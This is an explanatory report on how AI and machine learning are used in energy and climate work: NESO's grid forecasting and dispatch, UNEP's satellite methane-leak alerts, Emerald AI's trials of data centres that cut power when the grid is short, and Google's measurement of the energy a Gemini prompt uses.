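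NESO's published performance figures have mostly worsened so far, giving little sign that better solar forecasts are transforming the control room. According to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026), its day-ahead demand forecast was off by an average of 682 megawatts in the year to March 2026, compared with 628 over the previous five years. The largest cause was errors in forecasting sunshine. Solar output peaked at 10.8 gigawatts on 28 March, 4.1 the next day and 9.5 the day after. On 29 March the demand forecast was wrong by as much as 5.5 gigawatts.

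The carbon that NESO's interventions added to the grid also rose, from an average of 9.22 grams per kilowatt-hour to 11.55. NESO attributes the variation mainly to severe weather and other conditions outside its control.

The summer of 2026 was worse, with an average error of 813 megawatts in July, against 525 in the previous five Julys, according to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026). NESO's new solar models worked well under clear skies or full cloud but struggled when conditions changed, and faults in older software added to the errors. Wind forecasts improved, with an average error of 3.2% of capacity in July, against 4.3% in earlier years.

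The figures give no evidence that reserve or emissions fell in practice, but they don't prove that Quartz Solar failed. The demand figures are for forecasts made a day ahead, and Quartz Solar's advantage is greatest in the next few hours. Britain also has more solar panels each year, so the same percentage error is a larger number of megawatts. Nobody knows how large the errors would have been without Quartz Solar.

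Watt-Logic, an energy consultant's blog that is very critical of NESO, argues that the errors have become dangerous. In the late afternoon of 23 June 2026, demand exceeded the day-ahead forecast by more than 1,500 megawatts, and that evening the frequency repeatedly fell below 49.8 hertz, the lower end of its normal range. NESO had issued no warning that margins were tight. Watt-Logic compares the error with the 1,400 megawatts that NESO must hold in case the largest single source fails. This is a little unfair because NESO updates its forecasts during the day, but those updates aren't public. Ofgem, the energy regulator, confirms in its *End-scheme assessment of NESO's BP3 performance* (2026) that it is investigating how NESO handled the June heat.

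Even a perfect forecast would not let NESO switch off every gas plant, because large spinning generators also steady the grid's voltage and frequency, which most solar panels do not. In July 2026 NESO needed more of these generators because solar output was high, especially in the south-west, and its spending on voltage control rose by £6.5 million in a month to £40.8 million.

### Choosing which power stations run

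After forecasting demand, an operator has to decide which plants should meet it. Engineers call this the optimal power flow problem. In its simplest form, the operator chooses the output pᵢ of each plant i, whose cost per megawatt-hour is cᵢ, so as to

minimise c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

subject to three conditions:

- total output equals total demand;
- each plant stays between its minimum and maximum output;
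- the flow on each line stays within that line's limit.

The operator can't directly choose how much power flows on each line, because electricity spreads over every available path. Changing one plant's output therefore changes the flow on many lines.

Suppose wind farms in the north can supply 1,000 megawatts at £10 per megawatt-hour, and a city in the south needs 900. The city has gas plants that cost £100 per megawatt-hour, and the line from the wind farms to the city carries at most 600 megawatts. The cheapest way to meet demand is to use 600 megawatts of wind and 300 of gas, which costs £36,000 an hour. Without the line limit, wind could supply everything for £9,000 an hour.

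Real problems involve thousands of lines and plants. The full equations include voltage and are not linear, so finding the best answer is slow. Operators also want a solution that still works if any single line or plant fails, which adds a set of limits for each possible failure. They have to solve the problem again every few minutes.

Machine learning can speed this up. Engineers use an ordinary solver to find the best plant outputs for many thousands of combinations of demand, wind and sun, then train a neural network on these examples. The trained network takes milliseconds because it predicts the outputs directly from the conditions instead of searching for them.

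But the network's answers are approximate, and a small error can make a plan unusable. Suppose its plan for the example above uses 630 megawatts of wind and 270 of gas. This is only 30 megawatts out and costs £33,300, which is £2,700 less than the true optimum, but it overloads the line by 5%. The line could overheat or trip, which would push its flow onto other lines and might overload those too. The best solution usually lies exactly on a limit, so even a tiny error has a good chance of breaching it. Average accuracy is therefore a poor test of these models, and if a plan looks cheaper than the optimum, that is a sign that it may break a limit.

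Engineers can get around this in a few ways. They can use the network's answer as a starting point for the ordinary solver, which then needs fewer steps. They can have the network predict which limits will matter, solve a smaller problem with only those limits, and check the result against the rest. Or they can add a final step that moves the answer to the nearest plan within all the limits. Each method adds back some computing time but produces a plan the operator can use. Forecasting is an easier place to start with machine learning because operators hold reserve to cover forecast errors.

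Britain's grid operator, NESO, still often passes over cheaper plants for more expensive ones. It calls it a skip when the control room accepts an offer although a cheaper one was available. Skips made up 39% of the relevant volume in July 2026, down slightly from a year earlier. Limits on machines and lines make some skips unavoidable. NESO's Volta programme is meant to bring machine learning into these decisions as well as into forecasting.

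### Line limits that change with the weather

Line limits cost Britain far more than solar forecast errors do. NESO's balancing costs were about £3.1 billion in the year to March 2026, and the largest part went on working around overloaded lines. The £30 million saving credited to the solar forecast is 1% of that total. In March 2026 alone, NESO turned down 1.5 TWh of wind power, about 17% of what the wind farms could have generated. Much of the problem was that the network could not carry Scottish wind power south. If gas plants had replaced all the lost wind power at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the extra emissions would have been about 590,000 tonnes, nearly twice the saving that Open Climate Fix claims for a whole year.

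Operators can get more out of the lines they already have. A line's limit is often set by heat, because current warms the metal and a hot line sags towards the ground. The highest safe current is

I = √((cooling by air and radiation − heating by the sun) ÷ resistance)

Traditional ratings assume warm, still weather, to be safe. In a cold wind the line sheds more heat and can carry more current. If the top part of the formula rises by 44%, the current can rise by 20%. A dynamic line rating changes with the weather, using sensors on the line or local forecasts. Machine learning can help predict the rating hours ahead so that the operator can plan around it.

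In the earlier example, a 20% higher rating would let the line carry 720 megawatts. The city would use 120 megawatts less gas, and the cost would fall from £36,000 an hour to £25,200. Wind farms also generate most when it is windy, which is when nearby lines are coolest. But the hottest point on a line sets its limit, so one sheltered stretch can restrict the whole line. On a hot, still day the true rating may be lower than the traditional one. Some limits exist to keep the grid stable after a fault, and cooler weather doesn't raise them.

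In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that sensors and AI-based management could release up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing transmission lines worldwide. The 950 TWh that the agency expects data centres to use in 2030 is an average draw of about 108 gigawatts. But the released capacity would let lines carry more electricity, not generate it, and it helps only when and where a line is the bottleneck.

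### Why energy companies have been slow to adopt AI

Energy companies told the IEA in a survey published in 2026 that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier to using more AI. They also have fragmented data, equipment without digital connections, and worries about privacy and cyberattacks. Open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Open Climate Fix was able to start work because it could get satellite images, weather forecasts and estimates of solar output for the whole country. In most places a developer would have to negotiate for grid data before training a model.

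Money was a minor obstacle in Britain. Three extensions to the solar project cost £538,500 in total, and the reserve-setting project cost £400,000. Even a tenth of the claimed £30 million saving would cover both within a year. Staff time was harder to get. NESO says high turnover in its forecasting team made communication with the developers difficult. NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* reports that control room engineers worked shifts and were often too busy to attend meetings, so the project relied on one engineer who had moved to an office job but still worked a shift a week. The engineers liked the explanations that came with each prediction, which showed which factors had raised or lowered the recommended reserve.

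Old computer systems have also caused delays. NESO had expected to approve its new machine-learning models for national demand in the second quarter of 2026. In August it postponed the release to the third quarter because moving its IT to a separate system had caused long-running faults.

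## Finding methane leaks from satellites: the UN's alert system

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses machine learning to find large methane leaks in satellite images, then alerts the governments and companies responsible. By November 2026 it had confirmed action at 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). These emissions cuts are easier to check than those from better grid forecasts, because later satellite images can show whether a leak has stopped. But only about 13% of alerts get a response.

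### Why methane leaks matter

Methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, escapes from oil and gas sites, coal mines, farms and landfills. It has caused about 30% of the warming since pre-industrial times. Over 20 years, a tonne of methane warms the planet 81 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Over 100 years the figure is 28, because methane stays in the atmosphere for only about a decade. If emissions fall, the amount in the air soon starts to fall too, which does not happen with carbon dioxide.

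Fossil fuel operations emit about 124 million tonnes of methane a year, roughly 35% of the total from human activity, according to the IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*. The largest 10% of oil and gas facilities account for around 40% of the industry's methane emissions, so finding individual leaks is worthwhile.

### How a satellite sees a plume

Methane is invisible but absorbs some infrared light. Two public satellite missions, Europe's Sentinel-2 and America's Landsat, together photograph the same place about every two days using sunlight reflected from the ground. Both record one infrared band that methane absorbs strongly and another that it absorbs weakly, so a plume darkens the first more than the second. Comparing the two bands with an image from an earlier clear day cancels out most permanent features of the ground and may reveal a streak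 of gas trailing downwind from a well or pipe.

Cloud shadows, smoke and changes in the ground can look like methane plumes in satellite images. Wind helps to tell them apart, because a real plume changes direction when the wind does.

Imaging spectrometers, such as NASA's EMIT on the International Space Station, split light into hundreds of narrow bands to detect methane's full absorption pattern. They can detect smaller leaks, over darker and more varied ground, but they produce fewer images of any one place. Roads, solar panels and dunes can still cause false detections.

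Analysts using Sentinel-2 and Landsat images miss most small leaks. They have a 90% chance of seeing a plume only when the leak exceeds about 2.2 to 2.5 tonnes an hour. They could easily miss a site that leaks one tonne an hour, which adds up to almost 9,000 tonnes a year.

### From image to alert

UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) handles these images in five steps, which Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Artificial intelligence for methane detection*:

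1. At 06:30 GMT each day, a program collects new Sentinel-2 and Landsat images of more than 3,800 sites.
2. A neural network called MARS-S2L compares each image with an earlier clear one, taking account of cloud and wind. It estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a plume and gives the whole image a score.
3. Analysts open the images with high scores and check them against a physics-based calculation, earlier images and maps of wells and pipelines. They also estimate the leak rate. A plume needs three analysts' approval before UNEP sends an alert.
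4. If the plume is recent and the analysts can trace it to a facility, UNEP sends a report to the government's contact person and the operator. It gives the location, the likely owner, the leak rate and the number of earlier detections.
5. A case manager follows up after a few days and asks what caused the leak and what the operator has done. The satellites keep watching the site.

People have to do the later steps partly because nobody keeps a complete, current list of who owns the world's oil and gas facilities.

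### How well the model finds plumes

In the first published test, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) trained the model on images taken before December 2023 and tested it on 13,448 later ones (*AI for operational methane emitter monitoring from space*). The model found 77% of the plumes and wrongly flagged 9% of the images that had none. Only 37% of the images it flagged contained a plume.

Mateo-Garcia and colleagues, whose team runs the system, repeated the exercise with a newer version and every usable image from 2024. They separated the sites that had appeared in the training data from those that had not.

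| | Sites in the training data | New sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 27,874 | 15,655 | 43,529 |
| Images with a plume | 1,586 | 227 | 1,813 |
| Share of plumes found | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| Share of plume-free images wrongly flagged | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Share of flagged images that had a plume | 41% | 13% | 33% |

The model performs almost equally well at new sites by the first two measures, but seven out of eight of its alarms there are false because plumes are rarer, appearing in 1.5% of images compared with 5.7% at the other sites. The model correctly detects 176 plumes at the new sites, but it also wrongly flags 8% of the roughly 15,400 plume-free images, which produces about 1,200 false alarms.

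Analysts remove false alarms before alerts go to governments. Without that check, the false alarms would be a serious flaw. The team could also reduce them by raising the model's detection threshold. At a much higher threshold, 69% of flagged images had a plume, but the model found only 58% of the plumes.

The model is most useful for sorting images. When the older physics-based method was set to find the same share of plumes as the model, 79%, it also flagged 69% of the images without a plume. To find 500 plumes in the test images, an analyst would have to look through about 22 times as many images without the model as with it. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues say the model lets a team of five do work that would otherwise take dozens of people.

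The 79% is a share of the plumes that analysts could see in the same images, not of all leaks. A better check on small leaks comes from experiments by Stanford researchers, who released methane at known rates as the satellites passed over. The model caught every release above 3 tonnes an hour, but only 5 of the 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes. It raised no false alarms, but only six passes had no release.

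The system also detects leaks much better in some countries than in others, because these satellites work well over bright, dry, cloudless ground but not over snow, cloud or dark surfaces. The IEA estimates that Turkmenistan emits about 3% of the methane from the world's oil and gas production, and Russia about 15%. Of the 2,776 alerts that UNEP based on this model between January 2024 and February 2026, almost half went to Turkmenistan and seven to Russia.

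A second model searches whole scenes from the spectrometers instead of checking known sites. Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025), in *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*, tested it on 200 full EMIT scenes containing 311 plumes. A standard method raised about 79,000 false alarms. Averaging five neural networks cut that to about 1,500 while finding 207 of the plumes, so analysts still had to discard about seven false alarms for each plume found. Much of the difficulty came from cities, rivers and mountains, which were scarce in the training data.

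### A repair in Algeria

A gas disposal facility at Hassi Messaoud, an oil field in Algeria, had been leaking since at least 1999. Researchers had spotted the leak in satellite images from 2021, but it continued. From June 2024, UNEP sent repeated alerts based on the model's detections. Algeria appointed contact people, UNEP presented the case again at a training session in the country, and the officials promised to investigate. The leak stopped on 14 October 2024. Algerian officials and the operator confirmed that they had acted in response to the alerts.

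Mateo-Garcia and colleagues estimated the saving as follows:

- **Leak rate.** They averaged the estimated rates from the 2024 images, which gives about 3.1 tonnes an hour.
- **Annual total.** 3.14 × 24 × 365 is about 27,500 tonnes of methane a year.
- **Warming over 20 years.** 27,500 × 81 is about 2.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 4.6 tonnes per car, that equals the annual emissions of 484,000 American cars.
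- **Warming over 100 years.** 27,500 × 27.9 is about 770,000 tonnes, or 167,000 cars.

The baseline for these avoided emissions is fairly safe, because a facility that had leaked for 25 years would probably have kept leaking. The leak rate is less certain, because the satellites took snapshots on clear days and the calculation applies their average to every hour of the year. Even if the estimate is far too high, the saving would still be much larger than the model's own footprint. Developing the model emitted at most 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and running it adds about 2.5 kilograms a month. The leak matched the development emissions about every two minutes, even when methane's warming effect is measured over 100 years.

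### What happens to the other alerts

Many plumes never lead to an alert. In eleven months the spectrometer model helped analysts verify 2,851 leaks, and UNEP sent 834 alerts about them. Some plumes are too old to be useful, or analysts can't trace them to a facility. When Vaughan and colleagues wrote, UNEP also couldn't send alerts where it had no contact.

By June 2026 UNEP had issued more than 5,000 alerts, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). But the response rate was only 13%, according to UN News' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). New Energy World explains that UNEP's observatory calculates this rate as the percentage of leak sources it has had a reply about, out of all those it sent alerts about over twelve months. A reply counts even if nobody has repaired the leak, while some operators may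 fix a leak without telling the UN.

UNEP often sends several alerts about the same source, so the 46 confirmed cases can't be compared directly with the 5,000 alerts. The 2,776 alerts from the first model concerned 458 sources, about six each. If that ratio holds for the rest, UNEP has confirmed action at around 6% of the sources it has sent alerts about, though this is only a rough guess.

UNEP compares the benefit of the 46 cases to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year, but the comparison seems to count the methane the sources leaked before they stopped. The first 41 had released about 1.2 million tonnes since early 2023, according to Baker's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane 'super-emitters' since 2023*, and UNEP puts the latest five at 125,000 tonnes. Multiplying the sum by 81 to convert it to carbon dioxide equivalent and dividing by 26 million gives about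 4 tonnes per car, which is close to a car's annual emissions. The actual benefit is the methane the sources would have leaked afterwards, which nobody has measured and which could be larger or smaller.

These sources released 1.3 million tonnes of methane over more than three years, about 1% of what the fossil fuel industry emits in a single year.

### Who has to act

UNEP can't order anyone to fix a leak. A government official has to pass the alert on, and the operator has to send someone to the site, find the fault and pay for the repair. The work is often simple. In Libya the wind had blown out a flare, which burns off waste gas, and the operator relit it. In Oman workers fixed a faulty valve and a leaking pipe within 48 hours of the alert. In Kazakhstan the operator replaced a valve more than seven months after the model's last reported detection there. Some leaks are harder to fix.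 Repairs to a damaged well in Yemen failed, satellites detected gas there again, and the operator eventually closed the well for good.

Operators have less reason to repair leaks quickly if the law doesn't require it. Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026), in *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*, report that in October President Trump announced he was ending the Biden administration's methane rules, days after a satellite found a large plume near the Texas rally where he spoke. The US Environmental Protection Agency was also about to drop penalties for the largest leaks, and the European Union was preparing to delay its own methane rules. US and EU officials argue that the rules could make energy more expensive or scarcer. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, prepared with UNEP's observatory, offers governments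 technical guidance and suggests that alerts may need to be backed by further measures.

### Whether repeated alerts help

The best argument for continuing the alerts is that responses have risen. Governments and companies answered 1% of alerts in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to The Standard's *Data-driven action key in reducing methane emissions*. The number of confirmed cases rose from 25 in UNEP's October 2025 report to 46 in November 2026. Ten countries now respond to at least 80% of alerts, and UNEP, with support from Bloomberg Philanthropies, wants the worldwide rate to reach 80% by 2030.

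Persistence clearly mattered in some places, such as Turkmenistan, where an operator repaired worn pipelines after alerts in October 2024, May 2025 and June 2025. UNEP also publishes data on confirmed plumes every two weeks, so journalists, campaigners and people living near a site don't have to ask a government for it.

But the overall response rate has barely moved since 2025, and nobody has tested how much of the earlier rise came from publicity. UNEP was also persuading governments to appoint contact people and training those people, and the governments that agreed may already have been the most willing to act. Public promises to cut methane have a poor record. Under the Global Methane Pledge, countries promised to work together to cut global methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030. The NewClimate Institute (2026) found that most of the largest emitters had not reduced their methane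 since 2020, and found no evidence that signatories had done better than other countries.

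## AI data centres that cut their demand when the grid is short: the Phoenix test

In May 2025 the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 AI chips in Phoenix, Arizona, by a quarter for three hours, on two days when local electricity demand was peaking. Its software slowed or paused jobs that could wait. Demand flexibility is the ability to lower or shift electricity use in this way when the grid is short of power. Data centres that have it could connect to the grid sooner and might spare other customers some of the cost of new power stations and lines. But they would use almost as much electricity over the year as before.

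### Why a constant load is expensive to connect

Grid companies build enough power stations and lines for the hottest afternoon or coldest evening of the year, so much of the equipment stands idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, found that average demand on 22 American grids was only 53% of peak demand.

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts day and night adds 100 megawatts to peak demand. Planners normally give large customers a "firm" connection, which guarantees full power at all times. The data centre may therefore have to wait for new lines or power stations, although the existing ones could supply it in nearly every hour of the year. The wait can exceed five years in the United States and Europe, according to the researchers Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield.

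The alternative is a non-firm connection, which *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a report by the American electricity research institute EPRI and its partners, recommends for AI. The customer connects sooner, and in return the grid operator may cut the customer's supply when the network is under strain. In Great Britain the operator can cut it to zero, usually without paying compensation.

### What happened in Phoenix

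The test used Nvidia A100 chips in an Oracle data centre. The team labelled each job by how much its average speed could fall over three to six hours (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025, *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*).

| Label | Largest slowdown allowed | Typical job in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | Answering requests from users |
| Flex 1 | 10% | Answering less urgent requests |
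| Flex 2 | 25% | Adapting an existing model with new data |
| Flex 3 | 50% | Training a model |

Two local utilities set the target. Power had to fall 25% below its normal level over 15 minutes, stay there for three hours and then rise gradually, without a surge as the delayed work resumed. A simulator predicted how each job's speed and power use would respond, and the software chose among three controls:

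- It could lower the chips' power limit. They then run more slowly, but many jobs lose less speed than power.
- It could pause a job. A training run saves its progress first and resumes from the same point later.
- It could give a job fewer chips.

The software met the target on both days, 1 and 3 May. The team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs in all, and no job slowed by more than its label allowed. In one experiment, which replayed a Californian grid emergency from 2020, the software cut power by 15% and then by a further 10%.

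The controls worked in this test, but on a very small scale. At 400 watts each, 256 chips draw about 100 kilowatts, a thousandth of what a 100-megawatt site uses. The team measured power at the chips, which leaves out cooling. It also chose and labelled the jobs and measured in advance how each one responded, so no paying customer had to agree to wait.

The more machines run urgent jobs, the more the others have to cut. In one of the four mixes, 14 of the 32 machines ran Flex 0 jobs. If every machine draws the same power, a 25% cut overall requires a 44% cut on the other 18. If 60% of the machines were running urgent jobs, the rest would have to cut by 63%. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that inference makes up 60% of an AI model's yearly energy use, though some inference can wait.

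Most of the people who wrote the Phoenix paper work for Emerald AI, which sells the software. The company raised $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.05 billion, with Nvidia among the investors (Dina, 2026, *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*). Staff from one of the utilities co-wrote the paper, which makes its account of the power cuts more credible.

### Newer trials and contracts

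In December 2025 Emerald AI ran a five-day trial in London on 96 newer chips drawing 130 kilowatts. This was a harder test because jobs started and stopped at random and the software did not have their schedule. National Grid, which owns transmission lines in England and Wales, and EPRI sent 22 requests, some without warning. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software met every target.

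One test simulated the effects of a 2019 lightning strike in Britain, when the grid suddenly lost 1.38 gigawatts of generation and about 1.1 million customers lost power. The chips cut their power use by 30% within 40 seconds. In another test, they held a 10% cut for ten hours while the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of their normal speed.

In a separate trial, Emerald AI handled requests that can't wait by sending some to another city. It limited the power of 80 chips in Virginia for three hours, and about 10% of the requests went to an identical group in Chicago. Responses in Virginia started about 30 milliseconds later than usual, a delay few people would notice. The requests came from a testing program, not real users. Chicago's power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts, so this method helps only when the second grid has spare capacity.

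Larger projects are under way. In April 2026 Santa Clara's city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, announced a pilot of several megawatts at a data centre where Nvidia runs AI (City of Santa Clara, *Silicon Valley Power and Emerald AI Launch Pilot*, 2026). Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) describes a 96-megawatt site in Virginia called Aurora, due to open in 2026. EPRI warns that a site of that size is harder to control because the software has to coordinate power with cooling across thousands of chips.

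Google has gone furthest in applying this commercially. Google's *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* lists contracts with five American utilities under which the company limits or shifts machine-learning work at certain times. The contracts cover 1 gigawatt (Harder, 2026, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*), about a fifth of the average draw of Google's data centres worldwide in 2025. Before these contracts, a US Department of Energy report had found no American data centres except Google's that adjusted their operations to the state of the grid, according to Canary Media's *Google's new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*.

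In September 2026 Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched an alliance of 20 companies and organisations to persuade regulators to connect flexible data centres faster. Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, told reporters that sites should qualify only if their cuts are "verifiable and enforceable". The rules are still unsettled. In June federal regulators told grid operators to examine new options for connecting flexible customers. The same month, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported that utilities and data centres were still looking for common operating guidelines.

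### How much new load the grid could take

The Duke study is the main source for claims that demand flexibility could make room for a large AI build-out. Norris and colleagues used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 on 22 grids that serve 95% of US peak demand. They made the estimate for each grid as follows:

1. They found the highest demand in any summer hour and any winter hour over the nine years, and treated these as the most the grid could serve in each season.
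2. They added a constant new load to every hour.
3. Wherever the total exceeded the seasonal limit, they counted the excess as electricity the new load would have to give up.
4. They divided that amount by what the new load would use if it ran at full power all year.
5. They adjusted the size of the new load until this share, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen level, such as 0.25%.

Suppose a grid's record summer demand is 1,000 megawatts and the new load is 100. In an hour when existing demand is 930, the total would be 1,030, so the new load has to cut 30 megawatts to stay within the record. In an hour when existing demand is 890, the new load can run at full power.

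| Share of its yearly electricity the new load gives up | New load the 22 grids could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The smallest figure, 76 gigawatts, is about 10% of US peak demand. But the method leaves out the limits of transmission lines, and Norris and colleagues warn against reading the results as the load that grids could connect. This is a serious gap because data centres cluster in a few regions, where local lines may already be full. The estimate could also be too low, because grids have more generating capacity than their past peaks required, though operators keep some of it in reserve in case power stations break down. Norris has since joined Google, which would gain from faster connections.

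The new load would still need 99.75% of its electricity. For 76 gigawatts running almost all year, that is about 660 TWh, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Existing power stations would have to run more to supply it, and emissions would rise wherever those stations burn gas or coal.

### A 100-megawatt site

For one site, the 0.25% case works out as follows:

- **Full use.** 100 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 876,000 megawatt-hours a year.
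- **Amount given up.** 0.25% of that is 2,190 megawatt-hours, equal to shutting down completely for about 22 hours.
- **Average cut.** Spread over 85 hours, it comes to about 26 megawatts, or 26% of the site's power.

The average cut in the Duke scenario is almost the same as the one in Phoenix, but the scenario would be harder to achieve because its cuts are uneven. On the Duke figures, a site that takes its equal share would have to cut by more than a quarter in 35 of the 85 hours and by more than half in 12 of them. At the record hour, the method leaves no room for new load, so the site would have to stop drawing from the grid altogether.

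The deepest cut in the London trial was 40%. Colangelo and colleagues write that cutting power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 gigawatts. A 25% cut matches the average in the Duke study's 0.5% case, but software that can cut only 25% would fall short in the hours when the grid is shortest of power.

### Generators and batteries

A site can make up the difference with its own power supply. Norris and colleagues count on-site generation as flexibility because it cuts demand on the grid by the same amount, even if the computers never slow down. Most of that equipment has traditionally been diesel. If diesel generators supplied all 2,190 megawatt-hours at roughly 700 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would emit about 1,500 tonnes a year. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the site's grid electricity would emit about 350,000 tonnes a year, so the extra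 carbon is minor.

Local air pollution is a bigger worry, because every data centre in a region might start its generators on the same hot afternoon. The Nicholas Institute, the Duke centre that published the study, notes concern that diesel generators will run more often if grid operators disconnect data centres at peak times. Some developers are also building gas plants on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

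Batteries are cleaner to run, and the typical cut in the Duke study suits them. A 26-megawatt cut lasting 1.7 hours takes 44 megawatt-hours, and a 25-megawatt battery with two hours of storage could almost cover it. The battery would need to recharge before the next cut, and it could not cover a shortage lasting all day. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, about a fifth of their average demand that year.

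Operators are buying these batteries mainly to smooth rapid swings in the servers' power use. Thousands of chips often work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than 50% of the servers' rated capacity within a second, which is more than 50 megawatts at a site with 100 megawatts of servers. Emerald AI's software took about 30 seconds to make its fastest cuts, far too slow to smooth such swings.

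A battery can respond in time to absorb the swings, and it could also help the grid during a shortage. The two jobs compete to some extent, because a battery must stay partly charged to absorb swings in both directions. The IEA thinks data centre batteries could become useful to the grid if operators have the right incentives.

### Who pays for new capacity

Much of an electricity bill covers fixed costs such as power stations and lines. A new customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing these costs, or raise them by making the utility build more.

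Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A 100-megawatt data centre then adds 0.876 TWh of sales. The table shows what a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay towards fixed costs.

| Case | Fixed cost per kWh | Household pays |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | 10.0 cents | $1,000 |
| The data centre fits within existing capacity | 9.2 cents | $919 |
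| It needs new capacity costing $150 million a year, and all customers share the cost | 10.6 cents | $1,057 |
| It needs the same capacity but pays the $150 million itself | 10.0 cents | $1,000 |

In this example, bills rise if the new capacity costs more than about $88 million a year and everyone shares that cost. Demand flexibility helps by moving a data centre from the third case towards the second. The table leaves out fuel, and extra demand can also raise prices by making the grid use plants that cost more to run.

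The IEA similarly concludes that demand growth can lower prices where a grid has spare supply and raise them where supply is tight. Data centres are a particular risk because they arrive quickly and their oversized connection requests can lead a utility to build capacity that nobody uses. Its other customers may then have to pay for it.

Who pays depends on local rules. In Illinois, the utility Commonwealth Edison reported that large customers had paid 8.2% of the cost of connecting them and its other customers had paid the rest. Georgia's regulator now reviews contracts for customers above 100 megawatts and lets the utility seek longer contracts and minimum bills. An Ohio settlement proposed similar terms for data centres above 25 megawatts, plus collateral. In Indiana, consumer advocates and others proposed giving large customers a separate power supply and charging only them for it.

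Such rules have broad support. In a poll that Harder reported in September 2026, 84% of Americans were concerned about the effect of data centres on local electricity prices, and 79% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans wanted developers to pay for the grid upgrades they need.

Santa Clara shows that a city can have both heavy data centre use and low electricity prices. Data centres use 60% of the city utility's electricity and bring in 13% of the city's general fund revenue, according to The Silicon Valley Voice's *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand — and Soon Will Also Manage It*. The utility says its rates are 33% to 57% below those of neighbouring communities. But it is a non-profit that owns power stations and lines, so the data centres may not be the reason for the low rates.

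## How much energy and water a chatbot prompt uses: Google's 2025 measurement

In August 2025 Google became the first of the largest AI companies to measure what a request to its chatbot uses and publish its method. The median text prompt to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, slightly less than a television uses in nine seconds. It also used 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops, and caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions. Other estimates suggest that the energy figure is about right for a short text question. But it is a poor guide to AI's total consumption, because a billion such prompts a day would use only about 0.02% of data centres' electricity.

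### What Google counted

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the electricity that Gemini's machines used over a day or more by the number of prompts they answered. The AI chips used only 58% of the total. The table adds the other parts one at a time.

| What the figure includes | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips only, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 Wh |
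| AI chips only, average of all data centres | 0.14 Wh |
| Plus the ordinary processors and memory that support the chips | 0.20 Wh |
| Plus idle machines that Google keeps ready for busy periods and breakdowns | 0.22 Wh |
| Plus cooling and power distribution | 0.24 Wh |

The first row is close to what many earlier benchmarks measured, and the full count is 2.4 times as high. Google left out training, data storage, the user's device and the internet connection to its network.

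To calculate the carbon figure, Google multiplied 0.24 Wh by its market-based carbon intensity of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which gives 0.023 grams. It then added 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware. For water, it multiplied the machines' energy use, excluding overhead, by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average amount its data centres consume on site.

Two other estimates of energy use are similar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query but did not explain how the company measured it. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models in efficient, large-scale use. Alex de Vries-Gao's much-quoted 2023 estimate of 3 Wh was based on older chips and an older model.

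Benchmarks can also overstate energy use. AI chips normally process many prompts at once, which spreads their energy use over more answers, but some benchmarks send one prompt at a time. Two benchmarks of the same Meta model, Llama 3.1, gave about 0.3 and 1.7 Wh per prompt.

### What the median leaves out

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and would pull up the average. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but Google's total electricity use depends on the average, which the company did not publish.

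Google calculated the median energy per prompt in an unusual way. It worked out the average for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that answered the middle prompt. The result can therefore jump when traffic moves between models.

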